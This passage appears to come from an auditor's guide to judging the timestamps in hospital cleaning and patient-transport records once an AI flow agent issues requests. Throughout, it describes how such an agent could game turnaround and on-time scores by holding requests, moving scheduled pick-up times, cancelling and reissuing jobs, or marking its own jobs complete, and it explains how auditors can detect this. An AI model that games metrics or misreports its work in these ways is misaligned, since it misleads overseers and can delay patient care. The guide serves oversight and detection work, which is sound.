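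The inspectors found the corrections by counting the calls at each response time. In one trust without corrections, the count declined unevenly as times got longer, with no jump at 8 minutes. In some other trusts, it spiked at 8 minutes. Where there was an obvious break, the inspectors fitted a regression to calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most cases where they judged the break significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. One trust had spikes at every minute because of poor recording, as staff had entered many of the times by hand to the nearest minute.

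A hospital can run the same test on cleaning jobs around its 120-minute target. An excess of jobs just under the target could mean that someone edited times, or cancelled and reissued jobs that were about to miss it. But the test won't catch an agent that sends every request 30 minutes late, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a spike.

Bevan and Hamblin also describe a case very close to a held cleaning request. Emergency departments had a target to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals delayed the start of the four hours by keeping patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time.

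The current rules in NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) limit how much a delayed clock start can shorten the recorded response time. For all but the most urgent category, the clock starts at the earliest of three events: staff code the call, staff assign the first vehicle or other resource, or 240 seconds pass after the call connects. Slow coding can therefore leave out at most four minutes. Dispatchers who ask a crew to head toward an incident must also allocate that crew in the dispatch system, which prevents an unrecorded head start. An AI agent would create the same kind of head start in cleaning if it messaged a cleaner first and sent the formal request when the cleaner reached the door.

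Sending a different vehicle doesn't change the original clock start. When staff reassess a patient in a further call, they close one call as a duplicate but must be able to link the two for audit. The clock restarts if a clinician's assessment tool puts the patient in a higher category before a vehicle arrives. If the clinician upgrades the call without that result, for example because the caller doesn't answer, the original start usually stands. Nobody may change the category once a vehicle has arrived.

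Ambulance auditors can measure from the connection time, when the telephone company BT first tries to put the call through to the control room. This time doesn't depend on when ambulance staff choose to start the clock. Hospital auditors usually lack an equivalent, because there is often no comparable record of when a patient gets out of bed.

### Deliberate shifting and honest changes in timing

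A later ambulance case shows how hard it can be to tell a useful change from an attempt to ease a target. Between 20 December 2014 and 24 February 2015, South East Coast Ambulance Service held back some calls that the NHS 111 advice line had passed to it for an urgent ambulance. *A report and recommendations following a review of a project* (Elliott, 2015) describes how the service relabelled these calls from "Red 2", which had an 8-minute target, to "Red 3" and allowed a clinician 10 extra minutes to reassess them before it sent anyone.

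There was a practical reason for the hold. *External Investigation into the NHS 111 Call Management Partition* (Cro and Thomas, 2015) explains that paramedics had earlier reassessed calls after an ambulance had set off, and it sometimes arrived just as they were deciding that the patient didn't need it. The report accepts that the project may have begun with good intentions. A review in Medway Council's papers also gives difficulty meeting national response times as a reason for the project, and BBC News' *South East Coast Ambulance 'failure' over NHS 111 calls* reported that the trust had "dodged" those targets, so the trust may have had both motives.

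It was easier to judge how the service introduced the change than why. Elliott found no record that the board had discussed it, and the local NHS body that commissioned the service hadn't agreed to it. The service continued to monitor response times, but not in line with the national indicators, partly because some held calls ended in telephone advice instead of an ambulance. The project came to light partly because the commissioners asked on 3 February about a serious incident logged as "Red 3", which wasn't a standard category. They eventually linked 25 incidents to the project and thought that seven met the criteria for a serious incident, whereas the service had identified two. In a statement on a later review, South East Coast Ambulance Service (2016) accepted that its governance of the project had been inadequate.

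An auditor of a flow agent can likewise measure what a change in timing did before deciding why it happened. One way is to compare the recorded turnaround with the time from the nurse's discharge entry to completion over the same weeks. Suppose turnaround falls by 30 minutes after the agent takes over. If the time from discharge entry to completion also falls by 30 minutes, beds are probably ready sooner. If it hasn't changed, the agent is probably just making requests later. This works only if nurses enter discharges as quickly as before, and the agent's prompts could change that.

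The pattern of delays gives some evidence of the cause. A slow interface should delay requests by similar amounts whether or not the cleaners are busy. If the agent waits for a free cleaner, its delays will be longest when the queue is longest, and assignment will follow almost immediately after each request. The agent's configuration and change history may show whether someone set it to wait for a free cleaner, when they did so, and whether they told EVS. Even without such a rule, an agent tuned to reduce turnaround could have learned to hold requests.

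A hospital may also have a good reason to hold requests, such as keeping cleaners from walking to rooms that aren't ready. It can keep doing so and still count the held minutes. In the example where a 30-minute hold doesn't change when the cleaner starts, it would report an empty time of 181 minutes alongside the turnaround of 151.

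## Judging each field of a cleaning record

If a flow agent chose the request time, an auditor has to rely on the later entries: assignment, acceptance, scan-in, delay, cancellation, completion and inspection. Cleaners make many of these entries, but a supervisor at a desk or software can often make them too, and the row may look the same in each case.

### Who can write to the record

Allscripts (2022) describes a worklist, a screen that shows open cleaning jobs. Depending on their role, users can assign or release a housekeeper there, or mark a job as in progress, delayed, complete or cancelled. This is useful when a cleaner's phone runs out of battery or the cleaner forgets to tap. But the job gets the same "In Progress" status whether a supervisor clicks it from two floors away or a cleaner taps it beside the bed.

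Clicking a job's status shows the time of each step, but the "Req" box names only the last person to act. If a supervisor delays a job after it starts, the box names the supervisor. The cleaner's name still appears under "Assignment", which shows who had the job but doesn't prove who marked the start. The auditor needs the change history to establish who did.

The change history can also list the wrong person. In Allscripts, a supervisor can check a cleaner in for a shift and temporarily link a device to an employee. If two cleaners swap devices, each one's entries may appear under the other's name.

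Screenshots are a poor substitute for the stored times. SUNY Downstate's *Bed Turnover Worklist*, a quick-reference guide to the same product, describes status timers that switch from minutes to hours after 120 minutes, so a screenshot may not show whether a job missed a 120-minute target by five minutes or fifty.

A flow agent's account might have a role with worklist access, which would let the agent start and complete jobs itself. The scan-in and completion fields would then no longer be independent of the agent. The auditor should get the list of permissions for the agent's account before treating either field as evidence. If the agent has had this access, the change history can show whether the agent used it.

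### Assignment and acceptance

Software often assigns the job. In Allscripts, a matching engine rates the available housekeepers, and then either automatic dispatch or a dispatcher can choose one. Either way, the assignment column shows only the chosen housekeeper's name. VUMC says its EVS leaders get alerts about escalated jobs and can override the software's assignments.

When software assigns the cleaner, the assign time shows that a request existed and that the software treated a cleaner as available. It doesn't show that the bed was empty, because software that relies on the request would also send a cleaner to an occupied bed. If the flow agent itself assigns cleaners, the assign time is another entry made by the agent.

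A manual assignment shows that a person took an interest in the job, though perhaps only because someone needed the bed. The Allscripts worklist shows supervisors whether the bed is reserved for a new patient, which can help them decide when to assign by hand. Staff outside EVS may also be able to assign cleaners, but Northern Light Health warns that when surgical staff do this, it skews the EVS manager's metrics.

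Cleaners can also assign jobs to themselves. Epic's *Mobile Teamwork for Faster Bed Turnaround* reports that cleaners at Parkview Health do this on phones and tablets. The assign time then shows that a person saw the request and took the job, but the cleaner may have been on another floor and known only what was in the request.

A job can have more than one assign time. Suppose a cleaner gets a job at 14:05, a supervisor releases that cleaner at 14:50, and a second cleaner gets the job at 16:06. An extract with only the last assignment makes it look as if nobody was available for two hours. Allscripts requires a reason when someone releases a cleaner, so the job's history may explain the gap.

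Acceptance means different things in different products. The Allscripts (2021) mobile app guide defines "Acknowledged" to mean that the housekeeper has viewed the job. At Northern Light Health, tapping Accept also commits the cleaner to the job. Both entries suggest that someone using the cleaner's login saw the request, but neither shows that anyone has seen the bed.

A rejection is usually weak evidence about the bed. The cleaner rejects the job before traveling to the room, so the reason is probably about the cleaner, such as being busy elsewhere. A rejection is evidence against the request only if the reason is about the room and the cleaner had some way of knowing it.

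### Scan-in by room code, tap, phone or voice

The strongest form of scan-in uses a barcode or tag fixed in the room. The cleaner has to be there to scan it, unless they have a copy of the code. If the system distinguishes a scan from a manual start, a supervisor can't make the same entry from a desk.

A "Scan" button may read something other than a room code. In the Allscripts mobile app, it reads the patient's wristband, so it can't confirm that a cleaner was in the room after the patient left. The cleaner also acknowledges the job and taps "In Progress", but could do both from the corridor.

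Phone check-ins have the same weakness, because a call can come from anywhere. Before VUMC gave cleaners iPhones, they reported a room's status by calling an automated phone line. A call from the room's own phone would be nearly as good as a room code if the system logged the extension.

Voice replies can also be late. Vocera, which sells voice devices to hospitals, says that EVS staff often update their status irregularly because they have to log into a workstation and then the EVS system. Its product sends automated reminders, and the cleaner replies by voice that cleaning is in progress or complete. Vocera has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but its explanation is plausible. Any method that takes extra effort will probably produce late or missing entries.

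Reminders should reduce missing entries, but they can also affect the recorded times. If a cleaner starts at 16:21 but scans in only when reminded at 16:30, the scan-in is nine minutes late. If the reminders run on a timer that starts with the request, the scan-in time depends partly on when the agent made the request. An auditor can check for this by plotting the time from request to scan-in. A cluster at exactly 30 or 60 minutes would suggest that cleaners were scanning in when reminded.

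Some beds need two cleaning jobs that can run at the same time. In Allscripts, the bed's tile doesn't change to the "in progress" color until both jobs have started. A cleaner could therefore be working in a room that the board still shows as dirty, so the auditor should use each job's start time instead of the tile's color.

### A room-code scan compared with a remote tap

The likelihood ratio can show how much the form of scan-in matters. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor thinks before looking at the record that there is a 50% chance a cleaner had reached the room by 16:21.

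If a cleaner has reached the room, the record has a 90% chance of showing a start by 16:21, whether starts are logged by room code or by tap. Suppose a start also appears when nobody has reached the room, 2% of the time with a room code and 30% of the time with a tap. The tap rate is higher because cleaners tap on their way or supervisors click for them.

| Form of scan-in | Chance of a start mark if a cleaner was there | Chance if no cleaner was there | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a cleaner was there |
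|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room code | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 98% |
| Remote tap | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Room code, but some cleaners keep photos of the codes | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 86% |

The tap is still some evidence, but there is a one in four chance that nobody was there. The room code loses much of its advantage if cleaners find a way around it, so an auditor should ask how they use it in practice.

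A missing scan-in is weaker evidence if cleaners often forget to scan. Suppose only 60% of cleaners who reach a room scan the code promptly. A scan then has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.02, or 30, which is still strong evidence. Without a scan, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, which leaves a 29% chance that a cleaner was there.

### What a scan-in shows about the request

If the agent requests cleaning at 14:00 and a cleaner scans in at 16:21, the scan-in shows that the request existed by 16:21, but not that the bed was empty at 14:00. If the cleaner wouldn't start with a patient in the bed, the scan-in also shows that the patient had left by 16:21, so the request was at most 141 minutes early. With a scan-in at 14:05, it would have been at most five minutes early. The sooner a reliable scan-in follows the request, the stronger the evidence that the bed was empty when the agent asked.

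A short gap between the request and the cleaner's scan-in doesn't show how late the request was, and an agent that holds requests until a cleaner is free will produce many short gaps.

This reasoning applies only to cleaning after a patient leaves. Hospitals also clean occupied rooms every day, and some may record those jobs in the same system. A scan-in for a daily clean doesn't show whether the patient has left, so the auditor should first separate the jobs by cleaning type.

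### Entries that contradict the request

A delay or cancellation can be better evidence of whether the request was true than a normal scan-in. If a cleaner enters a delay at 14:10 because the patient is still in bed, the bed almost certainly wasn't empty when the agent requested cleaning at 14:00. Cleaners at Northern Light Health pick delay reasons from a list. Such reasons are most useful when the list separates "patient still in room" from other problems.

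A cleaner may mark a job as started and then find that they can't continue. Niagara Health's *CareAware Patient Flow* (2024), a planned workflow for a group of hospitals in Ontario, tells the cleaner to select "Undo Start", then enter a delay with a reason and an estimated time. The job returns to the queue, and the software sends it out again when the delay ends. If the extract includes only the final start, the auditor won't see that a cleaner had already started the job and had to stop.

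Many delays don't contradict the request. UNC Health Care's *Room Cleaning Pilot Education Stepdowns and ICUs* (2017) gives nurses up to 15 minutes after a discharge to get the room ready, including clearing the linens, with an exception for emergencies that make this impossible. A cleaner who records "room not ready" at 14:10 may have found an empty bed with the sheets still on. SUNY Downstate's glossary requires a set airing time before a housekeeper enters a room that held a patient in airborne isolation, so a delay for that reason suggests the patient has already left.

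The end of a delay is weaker evidence than its start. In Allscripts, the person who enters a delay chooses a reason and either a length or a new proposed time. By default, the delay ends automatically at the set time unless the cleaner stays with the job. If a cleaner enters a 30-minute delay at 14:10, its end at 14:40 doesn't show that anyone checked whether the patient had left.

Cleaners may also have a reason to enter delays that didn't happen. If the hospital subtracts delays from turnaround time, a false delay makes a slow job look faster. An auditor can check whether one shift or worker enters far more delays than others on the same wards. Notes on the job may also explain a delay, but an auditor could miss them. In Allscripts, the author of a note can make it private, so that only the author and people with the same role can see it.

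Cleaners who arrive late will miss many requests that were made while the patient was still in the bed. Suppose an agent requests cleaning for 100 beds, and 20 of them still have a patient who will stay for another 30 minutes. Cleaners who arrive after 10 minutes can report all 20, but cleaners who arrive after an hour will find every bed empty and report none, even though the agent made the same 20 mistakes. So an auditor comparing how often cleaners contradict the agent with how often they contradict nurses should use jobs with similar waits, preferably short ones.

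A cancellation can count for or against the request, depending on the reason. In Allscripts, users can cancel a job before or after it is assigned, or while it is in progress, and they must choose a reason. "Wrong bed" or "discharge cancelled" would count against the request. "Room has Already Been Cleaned", which Northern Light Health tells surgical staff to enter, supports it, because a bay that staff have just cleaned was probably dirty and empty beforehand. The surgical staff then set the bed to Available themselves, so it returns to use without EVS marking the job complete.

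Software can cancel jobs too. Vocera describes the Epic system cancelling requests, which also stops the reminders to the cleaner. If the agent can cancel its own requests, a cancellation may mean that it found a mistake or is about to reissue the job with a later start time. The auditor needs to know which account cancelled the job and whether another request followed.

SUNY Downstate's live board uses a color to mark requests that were opened and completed with the patient still listed in the bed. The agent may have asked too early, and someone then marked the job complete to clear it from the list. The patient may also have left without anyone entering the discharge, so the software still treated the bed as occupied. Or a cleaner may have worked around the patient. The first explanation counts against both the request and the completion, while the second counts against neither. The auditor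 should count these cases separately for the agent and for nurses, then check a sample to find the most common explanation. The counts have to come from stored history because the board shows only the current status.

### "Complete" and "clean"

A completion mark normally comes from the cleaner's last tap, call or voice reply. It shows that someone declared the job finished. As with the start, that person could be a supervisor using the worklist.

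In Allscripts, users can complete a job only if it is already in progress. A cleaner who forgot to mark the start has to mark the start and completion together at the end, so the row shows a cleaning that took a few seconds. The completion time may still be right, but the scan-in time is wrong by roughly the length of the clean. If several rooms have a start and a completion within the same two minutes, a supervisor may have been clearing old jobs from the list, so neither time is strong evidence of when a room was cleaned.

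Marking a cleaning job complete doesn't always make the bed available. Allscripts has a "Cleaned Delay" status for jobs in a delay period after completion, and a bed with two simultaneous jobs stays on the worklist until both are complete. An auditor who wants to know when the bed was ready should use the time its status changed to available. Other hospitals use the completion mark differently. Kingston, for example, had cleaners mark rooms clean on arrival.

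None of these times shows how well anyone cleaned the room. For *Assessment of cleaning and disinfection of Intensive Care Unit beds*, researchers watched five cleaners clean two beds each in a Rio de Janeiro intensive care unit between September 2023 and February 2024. Every cleaning, including the longest at 56 minutes, missed at least one surface, such as the headboard, the bedside table or part of the mattress.

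Before cleaning, a researcher also put a fluorescent marker on surfaces without telling the cleaners where, then checked for residue under ultraviolet light. The marker was completely gone in only about a third of 221 checks. Some surfaces that looked properly cleaned to the observer still had residue. The privacy screen, alcohol dispensers and feeding pump failed every check.

A third of the surfaces passed, but these could be spread across all the beds. The article's conclusion that only three beds in ten would be clean enough for a new patient therefore doesn't follow. None of the ten cleanings met the stricter standard of cleaning every surface. The study covers one unit on the day shift and didn't test for microbes, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that a cleaner can spend a believable amount of time in a room and still miss surfaces.

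A larger American study (Battjes, Teska and Nankoosingh, 2026) found better results for cleaning after discharge. It covered 91 discharge cleans and 638 daily cleans of occupied rooms at three teaching hospitals. Cleaners wiped 87–92% of frequently touched surfaces with disinfectant after a discharge, but only 38–48% during daily cleaning. The average daily clean took nine minutes. One hospital spent about twice as long as the others on each daily clean and still wiped no more than half of these surfaces, so a longer cleaning time isn't good evidence of a more thorough clean.

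There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The abstract appears under the title *Developing a Measles Flagging System within the Electronic Health Record*, which has nothing to do with its contents. It also calls the hospitals large but gives their size as "<500 beds", which may be a misprint for ">500". All three researchers work for Diversey, a cleaning supplier with an interest in how hospitals clean. They counted a surface as cleaned if they saw someone wipe it, whereas the Rio marker test also caught surfaces that looked clean but weren't. The 87–92% would probably have been lower with a marker.

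A hospital judging a flow agent runs the risk that beds become available sooner because cleaners are rushing. Turnaround and true empty time would both improve and the completion marks would look normal, so the hospital would need separate checks of cleaning quality to notice the rushing.

### Inspection

Some hospitals, such as MD Anderson in the study by Revis and colleagues, inspect the room before releasing the bed. In Niagara Health's workflow, cleaners work with other staff to restock and validate the room. The workflow has a step for marking the job complete before this check and another after it, so an auditor would have to ask which time the record stores.

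An inspection entry shows that someone approved the room, if the inspector actually visited it. How well it shows that the room was clean depends on who inspected it and how. The review *Environmental approaches to controlling Clostridioides difficile infection in healthcare settings* argues that visual inspection is too subjective and infrequent to measure everyday cleaning accurately.

Supervisors may also be too generous to their own department. ISSA's *Study: Independent Observers Best Monitors of Room Cleanliness* (2017) reports that EVS supervisors in a Duke University study judged 82.5% of surfaces, including door knobs, sinks and toilet seats, adequately cleaned. Research assistants passed far fewer, and Healio (2017), a medical news site, puts the difference at 30%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, recommends that people from outside EVS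 monitor the cleaning.

A marker inspection by someone outside EVS is the best evidence of cleanliness a cleaning record is likely to contain. But it provides almost no evidence about the request, because a room that is spotless at 17:10 could have been empty since noon.

| Field | Act that normally creates it | Who or what else can create it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
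| Assignment | Software or a supervisor gives a cleaner the job | The cleaner, ward staff or the agent, depending on permissions | The request existed by then | Whether the bed was empty, and whether the cleaner saw the job |
| Acceptance | The cleaner views or accepts the job | Anyone using the cleaner's login | Someone saw the request | Whether anyone went to the room |
| Rejection | The cleaner declines and gives a reason | Anyone using the cleaner's login | Someone declined the job | Usually the state of the bed |
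| Scan-in by room code | The cleaner scans a code in the room | Anyone with a copy of the code | Someone was probably in the room | When the patient left, and whether the request was late |
| Scan-in by tap, phone or voice | The cleaner reports the start | A worklist user, or the agent if it has access | Someone reported a start | Where the cleaner was, and when work really began |
| Delay | The cleaner reports an obstacle | A worklist user, or the agent if it has access | With a reason such as "patient still in bed", that the request was probably early | When the obstacle went away |
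| Cancellation | A user withdraws the job and gives a reason | The record system, or the agent if it has access | Depends on the reason, which may support or contradict the request | Whether someone cleaned the room anyway |
| Completion | The cleaner reports the end | A worklist user, or the agent if it has access | Someone declared the job finished | How thorough the cleaning was, and sometimes when the bed became available |
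| Inspection | A supervisor or other inspector approves the room | Anyone with permission to release the bed | Someone approved the room | Surfaces that only look clean, and everything about the request time |

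## Judging each field of a transport record

Unlike a cleaning job, which happens in one room, a transport job has a starting point and a destination, requires the patient to be ready to leave, and often has to meet an appointment. The record may therefore contain a scheduled time as well as a request time, which gives a flow agent another way to affect a score. The transporter's entries are also harder to interpret, because the same button can mean different things at different hospitals.

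### Requests and readiness

According to *CapMan*, a Niagara Health guide for hospital staff, the imaging department or clinic first sends the ward a prep request through an alerting system. A nurse acknowledges it, gets the patient ready, and only then requests a transporter. The transporter request is therefore a nurse's statement that the patient can leave.

If an agent requests the transporter as soon as the department sends its alert, the row will look the same, but nobody will have checked the patient. An auditor can at least find the requests that were sent before a nurse acknowledged the alert, if the alerting system keeps its history.

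Transporters may enter some requests after they have reached the patient. University of Iowa Health Care's *Transport and Dispatch* lists instructions for transporters at one site to create requests on their phones. A transporter who enters the request at the bedside will seem to have responded almost instantly, so these jobs shouldn't count toward average response times.

### How a scheduled time changes a punctuality score

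Allscripts' *Transport User Guide* (2022) describes a request form on which the software fills in the next available pick-up time and the requester can change it. A hospital can then measure punctuality at pickup:

lateness = arrival at the ward − scheduled pick-up time

In an invented example, a patient has an X-ray appointment at 14:40. The transporter reaches the ward at 14:15, leaves with the patient at 14:33 and delivers them at 14:43. The transporter is five minutes late if the agent schedules the pickup for 14:10, but five minutes early if the agent schedules it for 14:20. In both cases, every later entry can be accurate, and the patient reaches X-ray three minutes late.

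The scheduled time can also affect when the transporter arrives. On the Allscripts worklist, a job that hasn't started turns yellow shortly before its pick-up time (the recommended setting is 10 minutes). A later pick-up time delays that warning, so the transporter may arrive later and still be scored as on time.

Changing the pick-up time can also change the job's category. Allscripts treats a job as "scheduled" if its pick-up time differs from the default. If a hospital reports response times only for immediate jobs, an agent could remove a job from the report by moving its pick-up time a few minutes.

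For a round trip, Allscripts calculates the return pick-up time by adding a standard duration to the first pick-up time, so a transporter could be recorded as late for a patient who is still in the scanner. Niagara Health mostly avoids this by having staff request the return trip once the test is over.

An auditor needs every version of the scheduled time, because the last one may not be the original. BedWatch's *Service Control* advertises that requesters can change a job's timing, priority and locations after submitting it. Moving a pickup from 14:10 to 14:20 may be reasonable if the ward asked for more time, but if the agent made the change at 14:14 with no transporter nearby, it was probably protecting the on-time score.

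The appointment time is a better reference point if the imaging department sets it and the agent can't edit it. It also makes it possible to check whether patients arrived on time, which a trip's duration alone can't show. In the Quzhou study, Jiang and colleagues found that trips for hand, foot and trauma surgery took the longest, an average of 138 minutes from initiation to completion, but patients arrived an average of 45 minutes before the appointment. Ophthalmology had the shortest trips, at 35 minutes, but patients arrived an average of 22 minutes late. If completion and delivery are the same moment, the surgery jobs opened about three hours before the appointment (138 + 45 = 183 minutes) and the ophthalmology jobs only about 13 minutes before (35 − 22). The ophthalmology figures come from just 14 trips.

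### From acceptance to completion

Northern Light Health and Niagara Health both use the CareAware Patient Flow app for transport. Neither hospital group's instructions mention a location check or a compulsory scan. Unless a hospital has added one, transporters can probably press any button from anywhere. Allscripts worklist users can also make these entries from a desk, as they can for cleaning jobs.

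**Accept.** An acceptance shows only that someone using the worker's login took the job, as with cleaning. Northern Light Health tells transporters to go to the starting point after accepting, so they can accept from anywhere. Some jobs have an assigned transporter even though nobody accepted them. Zhang and colleagues report that when a job is offered to a group at West China Hospital and nobody claims it within three minutes, the software assigns it to the best candidate.

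**Arrival.** Neither set of instructions includes a button for arriving at the ward. Niagara Health's *Accepting, Starting and Completing a Job* tells staff to press Start when they arrive, so Start also records arrival there.

**Delay.** A transporter at Niagara Health who can't start a job chooses a reason and then either "Will Wait", which keeps the job with them, or a time interval, which frees them for another one. A delay because the patient isn't ready is evidence against the request, but it is weaker than "patient still in bed" is for a cleaning job. This is because a patient who was ready at 14:00 may be in the bathroom at 14:15, while a discharged patient seldom gets back into bed.

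**Request for help.** At Northern Light Health, a transporter who needs another pair of hands can press Request Help, and the app sends the task to the next available person. Pressing it at the bedside suggests that the request understated what the patient needed, but the transporter could also press it on the way, after reading the job's details. The auditor should check whether the helper's entries form a second row, because one trip could then count as two.

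**Reassignment.** Software can reassign the job, and so can a supervisor who is not near the patient. Suppose a transporter walks to the ward, finds the patient unready and enters a 20-minute delay. A second transporter later collects the patient without waiting. As with cleaning jobs, an extract with only the last assignment would omit the first attempt, which may have failed because the agent asked too early.

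The transporter should press **Complete** at the destination, once the patient has arrived and any handover is finished. At both hospital groups, pressing it also makes the transporter available for the next job. A transporter who wants a rest therefore has a reason to press it late, and one who is close to missing a time target has a reason to press it early, while still in the lift. The destination's records, such as an imaging check-in, can help an auditor tell whether it was pressed late or early.

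### What "start" means

Niagara Health's transporters press Start when they arrive at the job's location. Northern Light Health's press it when the job "is ready to begin", which could mean on arrival or when the patient is ready to leave. Both use the same app, so an auditor can't determine what the field means from the product name.

In Epic's transport app, "in progress" can mean that the transporter is still on the way to the patient. Scandit's *Safer Patient Transportation with Wristband Scanning* describes this workflow. Scandit sells barcode-scanning software that works with the app.

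Suppose the agent requested the X-ray trip from the earlier example at 14:00, and the transporter marked it complete on delivery at 14:43.

| When the transporter presses Start | Start time | Request to start | Start to completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arriving at the ward | 14:15 | 15 minutes | 28 minutes | 43 minutes |
| On leaving with the patient | 14:33 | 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 43 minutes |

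The patient took 18 minutes to get ready. Those minutes count as journey time if staff press Start on arrival, and as response time if they press it on departure. Suppose the hospital introduces an agent and, in the same month, tells staff to press Start on arrival instead of on departure. The recorded response time for this trip would fall from 33 minutes to 15, but the patient would reach X-ray at the same time.

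The definition also affects who gets blamed for an early request. If the agent requests a transporter before the patient is ready, and the start is recorded on arrival, the wait counts toward the time usually attributed to the transporter. An auditor who has only the start and completion times can't distinguish that wait from a slow walk to X-ray. A delay entry from 14:15 to 14:33 would distinguish them, if the transporter made one.

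*How to Manage Red Alert in Emergency and Disaster Unit*, the study of porters at a London hospital, has a similar ambiguity. It reports averages of 5.4 minutes to find a porter, 4 minutes for the porter to walk to the ward and 9 minutes for "migrating", which it defines as starting when the porter begins "to move to the patient". If this should read "to move the patient", the patient's journey took about half of the job. If the definition is correct as written, the 9 minutes include the porter's walk, so the patient's journey took about 5 minutes, or roughly a third of the job.

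### Wristband scans and signed tickets

Scanning the patient's wristband at pickup would be much stronger evidence than a tap on Start, because it would show that the transporter's device was beside the wristband, and so almost certainly beside the patient. If the software compares the scan with the job, it can also catch a request that the agent made for the wrong patient. The scan doesn't show when the patient left, because the transporter may scan on arrival and then wait 18 minutes. A second scan at the destination would show that the patient had arrived by then.

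None of the systems described here clearly requires a scan at pickup. Scandit presents scanning as a feature that hospitals can activate in Epic's app, and scanning isn't among the steps at Northern Light Health or Niagara Health. Zhang and colleagues describe wristband scanning as part of the handoff at West China Hospital, but they don't say whether a transporter can continue without it. An auditor can find out by trying to start a test job without scanning.

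A signature from ward staff can also confirm the pickup. Cooper University Health Care's *Tip Sheet Ticket to Ride Nursing Updated* (2025) describes a form, the "ticket to ride", that the unit secretary prints when the transporter arrives. A nurse then goes over the patient's name, destination and needs with the transporter, and both sign. If the record system logs the printing and staff don't print tickets in advance, the log gives an arrival time that neither the transporter nor a flow agent entered.

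The signatures show that the handover conversation took place, but not that the trip did. Cooper University Health Care's *Tip Sheet Ticket to Ride Radiology* (2025) tells staff to write "cancelled" on a signed ticket if the transport is called off, then put it in the unit's log. Cooper doesn't use this ticket for discharges, so an auditor checking discharge trips would need other evidence.

### Evaluations that rely on the dispatch system's own times

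Huang, Chiou and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Hospital Efficiency and Patient Care* that an automated system called Beacon cut dispatch time by 78% and pickup time by 32% at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. Beacon uses Bluetooth to locate staff and assigns jobs to those nearby. The figures cover daytime jobs from March to August 2021. Averaged over the six months, dispatch took about 1 minute 45 seconds with Beacon and 8 minutes 10 seconds with the traditional method, which relied on phone calls and on staff returning to base. Pickup took about 5 minutes 30 seconds with Beacon and 8 minutes 10 seconds with the traditional method.

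The two methods ran side by side on different jobs. During those months the hospital was moving emergencies to Beacon and leaving most other work to the traditional method, so transporters may have hurried more for Beacon's jobs. But Beacon had a similar lead in January and February, when it handled a small share of routine jobs, which makes it more likely that at least some of the improvement was real.

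At night, dispatch was slower with Beacon. In May it took an average of 74 minutes, compared with 24 with the traditional method. Yet only 33% of Beacon's night jobs were late that month, compared with 54% with the traditional method. The scheduled time may explain this. Beacon gives priority to jobs due for pickup within three minutes, so a job that someone enters an hour early could wait most of that hour and still be on time.

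The hospital also tried using Beacon for every evening job over 17 days. About 77% of the jobs went back to the traditional method because Beacon couldn't get a transporter to them in time. The jobs that stayed with Beacon were late 28% of the time, compared with 36% for the traditional method, but the traditional method had been given the jobs that Beacon couldn't do.

The 78% figure is also hard to interpret because the paper defines its intervals inconsistently. It describes dispatch time as the time from a job's creation to its completion. But in January, Beacon's daytime averages were 1 minute 18 seconds for dispatch and 4 minutes 43 seconds for pickup. A whole trip can't be shorter than the walk to fetch the patient, so "dispatch time" probably means the wait for an assignment. Software can shorten that wait by assigning jobs immediately, but patients benefit only if the transporter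 also arrives sooner.

The Quzhou study can't show whether its platform made transport faster. Jiang and colleagues found about 5,000 trips from before the platform's launch, but only 76 had usable data, so they made no formal comparison. Overall satisfaction rose from about 70% in October 2022 to 90% in September 2024, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the hospital changed the questionnaire two months before the second survey. The platform tracked transporters' positions, but the study doesn't use those positions to check the recorded times.

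Zhang and colleagues report that median dispatch time at West China Hospital was 4.56 minutes before the new system and 0.57 after, while median completion time was 45.5 minutes before and 24.3 after. The earlier figures come from incomplete manual records, and the researchers warn against treating the difference as the system's effect. They describe the 24.3 minutes as the time for emergency examinations in the abstract, but as the completion time for transport in general in the results. If it covers only emergency examinations and the older figure included routine trips, the comparison is between different kinds of job.

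At Medanta, a hospital near Delhi, porters began carrying Bluetooth trackers. Kataria, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Location Systems*, report that average turnaround fell from 28 minutes to 20 in one wing and from 26 to 18 in the other. They count turnaround from when a porter gets the job, which leaves out any earlier wait. That wait matters because porters didn't answer 175 of 285 calls in the three-week baseline. The baseline also has an average wait of five minutes for a porter and 15 minutes to complete a request. That total of 20 minutes is hard to reconcile with a starting turnaround of 26 or 28.

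Porters at Medanta report completion with a single action on the tracker, and they can also create tasks to block out time for breaks. An analyst would have to remove these break tasks before counting trips or averaging trip times.

Crothall's *Transforming Patient Transport at Scale* claims that turnaround at Mount Sinai Queens in New York fell from 33 minutes to 17. Staff hadn't consistently used Epic for transport requests before the change, so the two figures may not start at the same event. The program also expanded to emergency and radiology transport, which could have lowered the average by adding shorter trips. Crothall reports that the share of transporters arriving within 10 minutes rose from 49% to 77%. An auditor would need to know which button supplies the arrival time. If it is "in progress", pressing it on the way to the ward would inflate that share.

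| Evaluation | Clock start under the old method | Clock start under the new system | Independent check of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Probably the job's creation | Probably the job's creation | None reported, though Beacon located staff |
| Jiang and colleagues | No usable baseline | Initiation of the task | None reported, though the platform tracked staff |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear, from manual records | Not defined | None reported, though fixed readers logged tags at handover points |
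| Kataria and colleagues | Assignment to a porter | Assignment to a porter | None reported, though trackers located porters |
| Crothall | Unclear, as many requests weren't in Epic | Probably the request in Epic | None reported |

Four of these five hospitals already had location data they could have used to check at least some of the transporters' entries. A hospital evaluating a flow agent could keep such data from before the agent's launch and define each recorded time the same way before and after it.

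### What each transport field can show

| Field | Who normally enters it, and where they should be | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A nurse on the ward, software or the agent | That someone or something asked for a trip; if a nurse checked first, that the patient was ready | Whether the patient was ready, if the agent or a fixed rule made it |
| Scheduled pick-up time | The requester, the software or the agent, from anywhere | When the requester wanted the transporter to come | Whether that time was realistic, and whether someone moved it later |
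| Appointment time | Usually the imaging department or clinic | When the destination expected the patient | Whether the agent could change it |
| Assignment | Software or a supervisor, from anywhere | That the job existed and had a transporter | Whether the transporter saw it |
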